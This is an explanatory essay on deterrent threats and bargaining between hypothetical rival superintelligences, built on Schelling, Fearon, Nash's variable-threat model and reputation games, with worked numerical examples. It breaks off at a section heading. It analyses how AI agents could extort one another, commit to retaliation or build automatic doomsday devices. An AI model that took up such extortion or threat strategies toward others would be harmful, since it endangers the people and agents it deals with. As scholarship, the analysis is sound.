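# Deterrent threats between superintelligences: whether retaliation can hold a bargain together

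## What a deterrent threat is, and why the punishment comes late

A deterrent threat is a declared policy of harming another agent if it does something the threatener wants to prevent. Most of the theory comes from economists and political scientists who wrote about states and nuclear weapons, but it applies to any agents that can harm one another, can reason about each other's choices, and have no higher authority to enforce their agreements.

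Superintelligences, artificial agents far more capable than humans in nearly every field, could be in that position if more than one existed. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* describes a future in which no AI system has a decisive advantage over the others and no outside law binds them all. Leskelä thinks the ability to make binding commitments in such a future could stabilise agreements that benefit everyone, but could also make threats more effective.

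Two such agents, A and B, have different goals and resources worth 100 to divide between them. No court has authority over them, and either could start a war over the whole amount. Each must be able to inflict substantial losses on the other in a war, because bargaining theory explains little when one side is so much stronger that it has little reason to bargain. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the theory to conflict between AI systems and humans, and for this reason leaves out systems dramatically stronger than humans.

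### Threats, promises and commitments

The economist Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, used the word "threat" only for a declaration that one will do something one would clearly prefer not to do when the time came. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would want to call them anyway, but if he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat, since he would rather not. When A threatens B, then, A declares a policy of harming B if B does not comply, even though carrying it out would leave A worse off.

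A promise commits an agent to something that the other side wants. Any agreement that leaves one party with a reason to cheat depends on a promise, and promises can be surprisingly hard to make. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly swear never to inform on him, but they may find no way to make the oath binding. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a forum post on Schelling's book, points out that an agent never has to carry out a threat that works, but does have to keep a promise that works.

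Deterrence is the use of a threat to stop an agent from doing something it has not yet done. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's book *Arms and Influence*, introduced the word "compellence" for a threat meant to make an agent act. Schelling illustrates the difference with two cars. A driver who wants to stop another can park across the road and wait, leaving the other driver to decide whether to collide. Making a parked car move is harder, because the approaching driver has to go so fast that he can no longer brake. Compellence also needs a deadline and a statement of how much is enough. A demand to "withdraw" has to specify how far and by when, whereas "stay out of my region" is already clear and can stand indefinitely.

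Extortion is a threat meant to obtain a concession, made by an agent that would gain nothing from the harm itself. Schelling's example combines two games. In the first, the players' interests conflict and neither has a threat to make. In the second, both want the same outcome. If the games are played together, a player can threaten to spoil the second unless the other player gives way in the first. Schelling likens this to threatening to burn down the other player's house. B would be extorting A if it threatened to wreck a project useful to both unless A handed over 10 of its resources.

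A commitment is a step that ensures an agent will follow a policy later, even if it would then prefer not to. The driver who can no longer brake has committed to driving on. A deterrent threat requires a more complicated commitment, because the agent must bind itself to do harm if the other side breaches the bargain and to do none otherwise.

A threat or commitment is credible when the agent it is meant to influence believes it. If someone threatens to blow up both himself and his companion unless the companion closes a window, the companion will not believe him and will leave the window open, unless the speaker has left himself no choice but to carry out the threat. An agent could therefore be fully committed and still fail to deter another that does not know about the commitment, or could succeed with a bluff that the other believes.

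### The range of bargains that beat war

Suppose that A would win a war with probability 0.7, that the winner would take all 100, and that fighting would cost each side 10. The expected value of war is then

- for A: 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60
- for B: 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20

These add up to 80, so war wastes 20. A gains from any peaceful division that gives it more than 60, and B from any that gives it more than 20, which leaves A less than 80. Any division that gives A between 60 and 80 is therefore better for both than fighting.

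| Outcome | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, on average | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Least that A would accept in peace | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Equal split of the 20 saved | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Least that B would accept in peace | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The political scientist Fearon (1995) calls this the bargaining range in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. If the whole prize is worth 1, A's share can fall anywhere from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the costs of war to A and B. In his example, two parties with even chances of winning divide $100, and war costs each of them $20. War is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31.

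The model doesn't determine which division in the range A and B will choose. The 70 to 30 division assumes further that they split the saving equally, each adding half to the 60 and 20 they would get by fighting. Those two figures are their disagreement point, which is what each gets if bargaining fails. An agent with the power to destroy may be able to change that point.

Fearon needs three assumptions to show that the range exists. First, there is one true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, so each values a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as a 50% chance of getting all of it. Third, they can divide the prize as finely as they like. The range exists even without a court or a government. Contrary to a common view in his field, Fearon argues that the lack of a higher authority does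 not by itself explain why wars happen, because the parties still have something to save by not fighting.

Why, then, would they ever fight? Fearon names three possible reasons:

- private information: each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has a motive to misrepresent them;
- commitment problems: a division exists that both prefer to war, but at least one side would have a motive to break it later, for instance after a shift of power;
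- indivisible issues: the thing in dispute allows only a few outcomes, and none of them falls inside the range.

He finds the last of these the least convincing, since the parties can usually compensate each other, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisibility still leaves bargains that both sides would prefer to fighting. Goldstein expects the other two problems to be unusually severe between humans and AI systems, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and may rise suddenly. It is less clear how far this applies to two superintelligences, as they might be much better than humans at assessing each other.

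Deterrence bears most directly on the problem of commitment. If A and B agree to a 70-30 split today, B may see a chance to take more tomorrow. A cannot sue, but it can threaten to retaliate.

### Why nobody can punish a breach in advance

Suppose B breaks the agreement and seizes 20 of A's 70, so that each now holds 50. A had threatened to retaliate by destroying things worth 50 to B, which would also lose A 10. Before the breach, A had good reason to want B to be certain of this response. After the breach, A keeps 50 if it does nothing and 40 if it retaliates, and retaliating would not recover the 20. Schelling makes the general point that once the other side has done what the threat was meant to prevent, the incentive to carry out the threat is gone. The threat therefore has to work before the breach, by making B expect the penalty.

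If A attacks B before any breach, B suffers whether or not it keeps the agreement, so the attack gives B no reason to keep it. In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, the economist Myerson (2018) makes this precise: a threat's deterrent value is proportional to the probability of punishment after a provocation minus the probability of punishment without one. If the two probabilities are equal, the threat deters nothing, however severe the punishment. An early attack may even cause the breach, since a rival that expects to suffer anyway has reason to strike first.

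A can come closest to punishing early by redefining the offence. Schelling suggests penalising people for carrying weapons instead of for using them, and giving a man who means to kick a dog a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. Similarly, A could treat it as a breach if B masses forces near A's region. The punishment still follows an act, but a smaller one, and it comes while the larger act can still be stopped. This works only if the preparations for the larger act are visible, and B may still proceed in steps too small to provoke A's response.

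How much the delay matters depends on the kind of breach and on what the rival knows when it acts.

*A single irreversible breach.* B might destroy something irreplaceable or send out probes that nobody can recall. When a breach takes time, A can show B that the threat was serious by starting to resist, and B may stop partway. A has no such chance when the act is immediate and irreversible, so, as Schelling notes, any failure of deterrence is complete and final. If A and B will never deal with each other again, retaliating can't deter B from future breaches either.

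B's breach may disarm A, leaving A willing to retaliate but unable to. B then has no reason to fear punishment. Schelling observes that a side with too great a capacity for surprise attack may also endanger itself, by inducing its rival to strike first to avoid being disarmed. Threatening an all-out response to every breach makes this worse, because a rival that has decided to breach anyway then has a strong incentive to open with an all-out attack.

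B may be expanding through some distant region without ever having heard of A. Schelling did not discuss such strangers, but he insisted that a threat works only if it reaches its target. A kidnapper who cannot contact the family can expect no ransom, and the best defence against a threat is to act before anyone makes it. A's policy of retaliation, however firm, cannot deter an agent that doesn't know about it. B might guess that agents like A exist and that they retaliate. That guess could deter B, but A could do nothing to correct it or make it more vivid.

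If the rival B does not yet exist, A cannot deter it, because there is no agent to hold any belief. A can threaten whoever might build B, which is ordinary deterrence aimed at somebody else. It can also leave a declaration for B to find, which may influence what B does once B exists and has read it. If A instead attacks the potential builders to keep B from existing, that is a preventive war rather than punishment, because B has committed no breach.

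### The basic condition for deterrence

A threat deters a breach when the expected loss from retaliation exceeds the gain from the breach. With q for the probability of retaliation, L for the loss it inflicts and G for the gain:

q × L > G, or equivalently q > G / L

B has 30 if it keeps the agreement and 50 if it breaches, but it loses 50 if A retaliates. If q is the probability that A retaliates, a breach gives B an expected 50 − 50q, which is less than 30 only when q exceeds 20 / 50 = 0.4. At q = 0.3 B does better to breach, since it can expect 35, but at q = 0.5 it can expect only 25 and does better to comply.

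Here q is B's own estimate of the probability that A will retaliate. The condition also assumes that B is risk-neutral; a more cautious agent would be deterred at a lower q. To retaliate, A must detect the breach, still be able to respond, and be willing to, so q is the product of three probabilities. If B puts these at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, each given the one before, q is 0.36 and the threat fails, even though each probability is at least 0.5. A breach that disarms A lowers the second probability. If B's first strike has a 0.7 chance of destroying A's means of retaliation, q is at most 0.3, even if A is certain to detect the breach and to respond if it can. B's expected loss is then at most 15, against a gain of 20.

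The simple condition assumes that A leaves B alone as long as B complies. Suppose B suspects that A would inflict the same harm anyway with probability 0.2. By Myerson's rule, the probability of harm after a breach must exceed the probability of harm after compliance by more than 0.4, so retaliation must have a probability above 0.6. Doubts about A's restraint therefore weaken its threat as much as doubts about its resolve do. Myerson expects powerful states to find restraint harder to prove than resolve, so A, the stronger of the two, would probably have the same difficulty.

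A could also try to make L larger. A threatened loss of 200 would deter B at any probability above 0.1. Schelling doesn't object to large threats in principle, because a threat large enough to succeed never has to be carried out. Nor does the threatened act need to hurt the target more than the threatener. He says a threat is too large only when its size makes it hard to believe. If quadrupling the threatened harm cut B's estimate of q from 0.5 to 0.05, the expected loss would fall from 25 to 10, and B would breach.

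## How the power to destroy changes the terms of a bargain

The 70 to 30 division was based on what each side would get from war, 60 for A and 20 for B. If B planned to respond differently if talks failed, those two figures would change, and so would the division. B can therefore improve its terms by choosing a plan that makes failure worse for A, even though both sides want the talks to succeed.

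### Nash's model of variable threats

John Nash first took the disagreement point as given and selected the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over that point. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats can play a role. In an earlier version for the RAND Corporation, Nash (1950) described how to derive the solution both from axioms it should satisfy and from a model of the negotiation.

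The economists Harsanyi and Selten, quoted in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), say a situation allows variable threats if each player can choose among several ways of retaliating and commit itself to its choice. The threats are fixed if the circumstances alone decide what happens when the players fail to agree.

The model has three steps:

1. Each side chooses what it will do if talks fail, and commits itself to doing it.
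2. The two threats together determine the disagreement point.
3. The two sides divide the resources by Nash's solution, starting from that point.

Both sides know how the third step will go, so each judges a threat by the division it leads to. Neither expects to carry out its threat.

The calculation is simple when value is freely transferable, meaning that B gains exactly as much as A gives up. Let V be the total, d<sub>A</sub> and d<sub>B</sub> the disagreement payoffs, and x the amount that A receives. Nash's solution maximises

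(x − d<sub>A</sub>) × (V − x − d<sub>B</sub>)

The two factors always add up to V − d<sub>A</sub> − d<sub>B</sub>. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is greatest if they are equal, so A and B must gain the same amount over the disagreement point. Setting the factors equal and solving for x gives

x = V / 2 + (d<sub>A</sub> − d<sub>B</sub>) / 2

A receives half of the total plus half the difference between the two disagreement payoffs (A's minus B's), and B receives the rest. Threats affect only the difference, which A wants to make as large as possible and B as small as possible. Choosing threats is therefore a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a single value if both sides play as well as they can, so the division is unique.

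Suppose B switches to a threat that would do h more harm to A and c more harm to B. B's share changes by (h − c) / 2, so B gains from the switch if the added harm to A is greater than the added harm to B.

Threats in this sense need not involve violence. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives the example of two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and Vendor 2 earns $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Their combined earnings are highest, at $680, when Vendor 1 takes the beach and Vendor 2 the airport. If talks fail, both go to the beach, where Vendor 1 earns $300 and Vendor 2 earns $100. The formula gives Vendor 1 $340 + $100 = $440 and Vendor 2 $240. Vendor 1 would earn $600 alone at the beach, so it gives Vendor 2 $160 of that to stay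 at the airport.

### Dividing 100 under different threats

The same formula gives the agreement A and B would reach under different threats. A payoff of zero means ending up with nothing, and a negative payoff is worse than that, as when B fills a region with things A doesn't want to exist.

| What happens if talks fail | A's payoff from failure | B's payoff from failure | A's share in peace | B's share in peace |
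|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary war | 60 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| B destroys everything on both sides | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| B destroys only its own holdings | 60 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| B creates things A hates and loses all its own | −40 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Both create things the other hates and lose all their own | −40 | −40 | 50 | 50 |

If B can destroy everything, A loses 60 and B loses 20 when they fail to agree. The threat of mutual ruin favours the agent with less to lose, so B's share rises by 20, half the difference between the two losses. A's advantage in an ordinary war no longer matters, because both agents would end with nothing.

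B would not threaten to destroy only its own holdings. It would lose 20 and A would lose nothing, so B's share would fall by 10.

Creating things that A hates is far more effective. It lowers the value of failure by 100 for A, from 60 to −40, and by only 20 for B, so B's share rises by 40. If B could make failure worth −100 to A, A's share would fall to zero. A worse threat would gain B nothing more, since A would have nothing left to hand over.

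When each agent can threaten to create things the other hates, both do. If B makes this threat and A plans only for ordinary war, A gets 30, but if A makes the same kind of threat, it gets 50. The same is true for B. The terms of the bargain are then the same as under threats of total destruction, but if talks fail, the two agents end up with a combined −80, compared with 80 after an ordinary war. If talks have a 5% chance of failing, the combined expected loss is 9, compared with 1 if failure led to ordinary war.

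In an example from the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob own $10,000 each, and Alice can destroy all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself. She demands $1,000, but by Nash's formula she could get much more. If they reached no deal and she carried out her threat, she would have $9,500 and Bob would have nothing. The formula therefore has Bob pay her $4,750, which would leave her with $14,750. If Bob had the same power over her money, the threats would cancel and neither would pay.

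### The cooperative-competitive value

Kalai and Kalai give the formula a more general form, which they call the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. They split any two-player game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each player receives half the difference between its own payoff and its rival's, so they want opposite things. For an outcome that pays a to one player and b to the other, this gives

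(a, b) = ((a + b) / 2, (a + b) / 2) + ((a − b) / 2, (b − a) / 2)

The coco value adds the best result of the cooperative part to the result of the competitive part when both sides play it well. With ordinary war as the threat, A and B get 50 each from cooperation, and competition moves 20 from B to A. Kalai and Kalai show that, for two players with full information and transferable value, the solutions that Nash, Raiffa and Selten proposed separately all agree with this value. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) extends it to any number of players.

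Kalai and Kalai also prove that the coco value is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms, two of which matter for threats. One of these, payoff dominance, requires that a player that does better than its rival in every outcome receive at least as much as the rival. In one of their examples, a player can either cooperate, which gives both players 2, or punish, which leaves the rival with 0. If the punisher still gets 2 when it punishes, the coco value is 3 for the punisher and 1 for the rival. If punishing leaves the punisher with a large loss, the coco value is 2 for each player, so the threat gains the punisher nothing. A popular alternative depends only on what each player can guarantee itself, so it gives the punisher 3 in both cases, however much the punisher would lose by punishing.

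Under the axiom of monotonicity, a player never loses by having an extra option. Kalai and Kalai defend this with an example of two neighbours who share a lawn that one of them has to water. If a neighbour whose sprinkler broke could enjoy the lawn without paying, each would have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. The axiom looks less attractive when the extra option is a weapon, because an agent that invents a way to do more harm to its rival never gets worse terms and often gets better ones. For this reason, some later researchers look for bargaining solutions that threats cannot affect.

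### What the formula assumes

The formula depends above all on threats being binding. If B threatens to destroy everything and talks fail, B will fight an ordinary war instead unless it is committed to the threat, because war still leaves it with 20. If A foresees this, it will treat 60 for A and 20 for B as the disagreement point, and B will get 30 instead of 50.

Neither side is allowed to bind itself before the other can respond. One neighbour could walk away and leave the other to water the shared lawn unpaid. The other could leave first, after giving her gardener an irrevocable instruction to water the lawn only in return for $4. Kalai and Kalai treat the coco value as a balance between such contradictory commitments, but the value does not explain what stops either neighbour from committing first.

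The final agreement must also be binding. Kalai and Kalai note that countries may have no arbitrator who can monitor a deal and enforce it. A and B are in the same position, so the formula describes the terms they would reach but does not show that they would keep to them. The formula also assumes that both know all the payoffs and that neither minds risk.

Nash's solution then divides the gains equally, but Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, object that power should influence this step too. They consider two siblings who dispute an inheritance of €10. A lawsuit would waste €7 and leave the siblings with €2 and €1. Nash's solution gives each sibling half of the €7 saved by settling, so they end up with €5.50 and €4.50. Esteban and Sákovics argue that the siblings could also fight over that €7, and that the stronger would again expect twice as much as the weaker. Repeating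 the argument for whatever remains leads to €6.67 and €3.33.

If every smaller war went in the same proportions as the large one, their argument would give A and B a 75 to 25 split. It gives no unique answer when failure means that both lose everything, because it has to start from an agent that could save something by fighting. Equal division may therefore be a better guess for mutual destruction than for ordinary war, though neither model proves it. In *Profit-sharing in a collusive industry*, a study of how firms in a cartel share profits, Osborne and Pitchik like the fact that Nash's variable-threat solution gives a unique result. They think its weakness is the lack of a well-formulated analysis of the players' separate choices behind it, although Selten's axioms support it.

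The rule that a threat must hurt the rival more than oneself applies to bargaining over open terms, not to deterrence in general. In his course notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) rejects the common claim that a threat is credible only if it would hurt the opponent more, as did Schelling. In Nash's model, however, the terms depend on who would lose more, because each side can answer with a threat of its own and nobody has fixed the demand in advance.

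### Attack, defence and scorched earth

B can threaten total destruction only if A cannot protect itself. Suppose A can shield a fraction s of its 60, while B would still lose everything by attacking. If bargaining fails, A keeps 60s and B keeps nothing, so A's share in peace is 50 + 30s. B gets more than its original 30 only if s is less than two thirds. At exactly two thirds, each would lose 20 in an attack, so B would gain nothing by threatening one.

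When attack takes fewer resources than defence, the side that is weaker in an ordinary war therefore benefits, as long as it can still launch the attack. When defence takes fewer resources, the terms stay closer to the 70 to 30 split that ordinary strength would produce. A shield also limits what A loses if talks fail, but B can get around it by threatening something that A cares about and cannot shield, such as harm that B could inflict in its own territory.

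The speed at which an agent can burn resources matters when its rival hopes to capture them. A's war payoff of 60 came from 0.7 × 100 − 10, where the 100 included everything B would lose in defeat. Suppose a losing B can burn 20 of this before A arrives. A's payoff from war falls to 0.7 × 80 − 10 = 46. B's stays at 20, because B burns only what it would have lost anyway. The division in peace becomes 63 to 37. If A is fast enough to save half of what B tries to burn, its payoff from war is 53 and the division is 66.5 to 33.5.

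This is why threatening to burn one's own holdings can be either useless or effective. In the table, B lost 20 by burning its holdings and A lost nothing. If B burns them only after being defeated, B loses nothing more and A loses what it would have won. A can make the same threat but would carry it out less often, since it expects to lose only three times in ten. If each side would burn 20 in defeat, war is worth 46 to A and 14 to B, and they settle on 66 for A and 34 for B, so B still gains overall when both can make the threat.

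### Agents whose value flattens

So far, each agent has valued 20 units exactly twice as much as 10. An agent may instead value each additional unit less than the last. Nash's rule of maximising the product of the gains still applies in that case, but the formula doesn't, because one agent can lose more value from a transfer than the other gains.

Suppose that A values x units at √x, B still values every unit equally, and the 60 and 20 units from war are certain. If failure means war, A receives 69.8, almost the same as before. If B can destroy everything, A receives only 33.3, instead of the 50 it would receive if it also valued every unit equally. A values the first few units much more than the last few, so it will give up a lot to avoid ending with nothing.

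If B is the agent whose value flattens, the threat of total destruction raises its share only from 29.5 to 33.3. The threat is therefore most useful to an agent whose value rises in proportion to its resources, and against one whose value flattens.

A superintelligence with a mixture of preferences could start out easy to satisfy and become harder to satisfy as it grew richer. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people who become extremely rich will use most of their resources to satisfy whichever of their preferences have the least diminishing returns. These need not be altruistic, since someone could want ever more galaxies as collector's items. The argument is about people with such a mixture, but it would also apply to an AI system that had one.

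### Arming as waste

Threats in Nash's model use no resources unless someone carries them out, but weapons must be paid for in advance, even if talks succeed. Suppose an agent can pay 10 for a weapon that lowers its rival's payoff by 30 if talks fail. If only B buys one, the total to be divided falls to 90, and if talks fail, A gets 30 and B gets 10. They settle on 55 for A and 35 for B, which is 5 more than B would get without the weapon.

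A then has reason to buy one too. The total falls to 80, failing to agree would leave A with 20 and B with −20, and they settle on 60 for A and 20 for B. Each is 10 worse off than if neither had armed, and peace now gives each what it originally expected from war. In general, buying a weapon benefits the buyer if it would do the rival harm worth more than twice its price. A threat that requires no purchase only needs to hurt the rival more than the side making it, because that side suffers the harm only if they fail to agree.

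Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, study this problem with two agents who dispute a piece of land. Each agent divides its resources between productive labour and "guns", which can also stand for things like legal costs. More guns raise an agent's chance of winning a conflict, and so its disagreement payoff, but leave less labour to work the land. After arming, the agents divide the land by a rule they both expect, and the economists compare three:

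- Split the surplus: both agents gain the same amount over their disagreement payoffs.
- Equal sacrifice: both agents give up the same amount from the best result they could have hoped for.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which lies between these two.

When the agents are identical, every rule gives each of them half the land, so all the guns are wasted. Anbarci and colleagues prove that the agents arm most when they split the surplus and least under equal sacrifice, so both are better off under equal sacrifice. When they split the surplus, an agent gets the whole benefit of raising its disagreement payoff, while both lose from the smaller total. Equal sacrifice makes the division less sensitive to disagreement payoffs. Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against threats can have real effects, even when everyone continues to arm.

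The result helps A and B less than it seems to. In numerical tests, Anbarci and colleagues found that the ranking could fail if the agents were different enough. The result also depends on extra land being worth less to an agent that already has plenty. If value is proportional to resources, A can hope for at most 80 and B for at most 40. If each sacrifices 10, they reach 70 to 30, the same division as splitting the surplus, so adopting equal sacrifice would not reduce arming. A norm of always dividing 50 to 50 would remove the incentive to arm, but A would refuse it because it expects 60 from war.

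### What executed threats could cost

Talks may still fail, through error or because one side refuses to give in. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how this would affect a future in which groups with different values trade. Without threats, trade could go very well. One group might turn the Milky Way into a utopia by common-sense standards, while total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, made every other reachable galaxy a utopia by their own standards.

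Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that carrying out such threats could destroy most of the value of the future, even if doing so used only a small fraction of all resources. They say they have not looked into threats in depth.

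Even a small fraction of resources spent on carrying out threats can destroy much of the future's value if harm outweighs good by enough. Let f be that fraction, and let k be the amount of good that one unit spent on harm cancels. If everything else goes to good purposes, the future keeps 1 − f − kf of its possible value. When f is 1%, the future keeps 98% of that value if k is 1, half if k is 49, and none if k is 99. When f is 10%, it loses half if k is 4.

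The argument therefore holds only if either bad things matter morally much more than good ones, or producing harm takes far fewer resources than producing good. Moorhouse and MacAskill name both conditions. Neither is far-fetched, but someone who rejects both has little reason to worry about threats that agents rarely carry out.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider views on which good things stop adding value beyond some ceiling. Suppose the future has 100 units of resources and 10 units of good reach the ceiling. On one version of the view, harm is subtracted from the total good before the ceiling applies. One unit spent on harm then makes no difference even at a k of 50, because 49 units of good remain and only 10 are needed. They expect executed threats to do serious damage on such a view if bad things weigh heavily, but on this version that is true only if the harm also uses up the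 spare good.

On the other version, only good things are subject to the ceiling, and harm counts separately without limit, so good beyond the ceiling can't offset harm. With k at 1, spending 1% of resources on harm leaves a net value of 9 out of a possible 10. In a future with a hundred times the resources, the same 1% produces 100 units of harm against at most 10 units of good, which is far worse than nothing. Executed threats therefore do more damage on this version as resources grow.

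Threats that succeed can also cause losses, whatever the moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with the correct values may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. In the example, B threatens to create things A hates. A receives 50 if it answers in kind and 30 if it does not. A keeps less if it objects more strongly to what B could create.

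## What makes a threat believable

B will comply only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 0.4, but retaliating would leave A worse off. A therefore needs a way to convince B that it would retaliate anyway.

### Solving the threat game backwards

In the simplest version of the game, A has declared that it will retaliate against a breach. B then either complies or breaches. If B breaches, A either retaliates or does nothing, and the game ends.

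| What happens | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| B complies | 70 | 30 |
| B breaches and A does nothing | 50 | 50 |
| B breaches and A retaliates | 40 | 0 |

Solving such a game starts with the last choice. After a breach, A does better by doing nothing. B foresees this, compares 50 with 30, and breaches. Extortion has the same structure. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat only leaves the threatener worse off, so a target that foresees this refuses.

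A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. This game has two kinds. In one, B breaches and A does nothing in response. In the other, A plans to retaliate against a breach and B complies. A loses nothing by planning to retaliate, because it never has to do so when B complies.

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which rules out the second kind. It requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame, meaning whatever remains to be played from a given point. After a breach, only A's choice remains, and A does better by not retaliating. By this standard, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda, rational agents never carry out threats in a one-shot game because the threats are not credible. Some philosophers reject the standard and argue that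 retaliating can be rational if it was rational to adopt a policy of retaliation.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. People typically reject unfair offers, even though doing so costs them money. The Effective Altruism Foundation suggests that AI systems trained alongside other agents might acquire similar habits. A rival that knew a system had such a habit would have reason to believe its threat to retaliate, even if retaliating would leave the system worse off.

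### Why more rivals do not solve the problem

A might be expected to retaliate if it had other rivals to impress. Selten examined this idea in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), which imagines a store with branches in 20 towns. A local competitor in each town decides in turn whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, the store earns 5 in that town. If the competitor enters, the store can share the market, which earns them 2 each, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing. Everyone knows these figures and sees what happened in the earlier towns.

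In the twentieth town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market, and the last competitor enters. Since that competitor will enter whatever happens, a price war in the nineteenth town would achieve nothing, and the store shares there too. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so all 20 competitors enter and the store earns 40. It would earn 90 if fighting the first two kept out the other 18.

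Selten accepted the logic but said that if he were the store, he would fight the early entrants anyway, which is why he called the result a paradox. The argument works only if the players know which town is last and the entrants are completely certain of the store's motives.

### Removing one's own options

A threat becomes credible if the party making it has no choice but to retaliate, or would lose more by doing nothing than by retaliating. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the example of two drivers heading straight for each other. If one visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

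A could get a similar effect with a deposit. Suppose it gives 15 to a third agent, which will keep the money if B breaches and A fails to retaliate. After a breach, A would have 35 if it did nothing and 40 if it retaliated, so it would retaliate. Any deposit above 10 seems enough.

But B could breach and then offer A 6 to do nothing. A would have 41 instead of 40, and B would have 44 instead of the 30 it gets by complying. To prevent this, the deposit must exceed 30, so that B would have to pay back everything it had gained. The holder must also be able to recognise a breach and refuse bribes from both sides, since after a breach both would prefer that it returned the money. If A and B had a third party that reliable, they might be able to use it to enforce the agreement itself.

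Some steps that make a threat believable need no third party. Leskelä mentions armies that mobilise troops who would be too difficult to recall. But this commits a state to fighting even if its rival complies, so it is poorly suited to deterrence. Removing options works best when the threat requires only a single act, such as blocking a road.

### Automatic retaliation

A could also hand the decision to a machine. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn described a hypothetical "doomsday machine", a computer connected to sensors and to enough bombs to destroy all human life. It would set off the bombs automatically if an attack passed a fixed limit, and nobody could stop it. Kahn accepted that such a machine would be frightening and almost certain to respond, but he thought it unacceptable because nobody could control it and a failure would kill too many people.

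An automatic device deters B only if B knows about it, cannot disable it, and believes that A cannot switch it off. The Soviet Union presumably built systems that could launch a nuclear strike based on sensor readings alone, but Leskelä notes that it told outsiders little about them.

Nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because of the lack of human control. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz that suggests this.

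It also makes mistakes harder to correct. Unusual weather has contributed to false alarms and near-launches in nuclear systems. A device with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year has a 63% chance of at least one in a century, and A and B might want their agreement to last much longer than that. They could survive an error if the device only inflicted the loss of 50 on B and a loss of 10 on A, but not if it were a doomsday machine.

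Simple devices are also poor at identifying complicated breaches. Sensors can detect an explosion, but they may miss a disguised weapons programme or a breach made up of many small transfers. A more intelligent device could recognise these, but B would find its behaviour harder to predict.

### Reputation

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) dropped Selten's assumption that everyone knows the store's motives. Both showed that a little doubt can make deterrence work. If competitors suspect that the store might be the kind that always fights, even an ordinary store has reason to fight early entrants to maintain that suspicion.

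Suppose A deals with two rivals in turn, each with the same payoffs as B. Both initially think there is a 0.2 chance that A is bound to retaliate. Otherwise, A has its ordinary payoffs and would retaliate only if that gave it a higher payoff. The second rival complies only if it thinks the chance that A is bound is at least 0.4, so it would breach if its estimate stayed at 0.2.

If the first rival breaches, retaliating costs an ordinary A 10 but saves it 20 if the second rival then complies. If an ordinary A always retaliated, the second rival would learn nothing from it and would breach anyway. If an ordinary A never retaliated, a single act of retaliation would prove that A was bound, so an ordinary A would gain by imitating one. In equilibrium, an ordinary A retaliates with probability 0.375. By Bayes' rule, the second rival's belief that A is bound then rises to

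0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375) = 0.4

When the chance of retaliation is 0.4, the second rival is indifferent between complying and not complying. It complies half the time, so that A's loss from retaliating equals the loss of 10 that A expects retaliation to prevent. The first rival complies because its total chance of facing retaliation is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, which is more than 0.4.

When A has n rivals left, the next one complies if it thinks the probability that A is bound is above 0.4<sup>n</sup>. This threshold is 0.16 for two rivals, about 0.01 for five and about 0.0001 for ten. With enough rivals left, the next one needs hardly any evidence that A is bound in order to comply.

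With only one rival, the threshold is 0.4 again, the same as without reputation. This is the case when two superintelligences face each other once, with no audience. Retaliating would not build A's reputation with anyone, so B has to judge A by what it already knows. A's record in earlier dealings might help, but only if B thinks A would behave the same way now.

Leskelä gives a reason to doubt that past retaliation makes later threats believable. When the stakes rise over time, most agents have reason to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they mean to do later. Agents competing to expand may also expect fewer future dealings as the stakes rise, because one of them could eliminate the others. B therefore learns little about what A would do in a final confrontation from seeing A retaliate over small breaches.

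### Leaving something to chance

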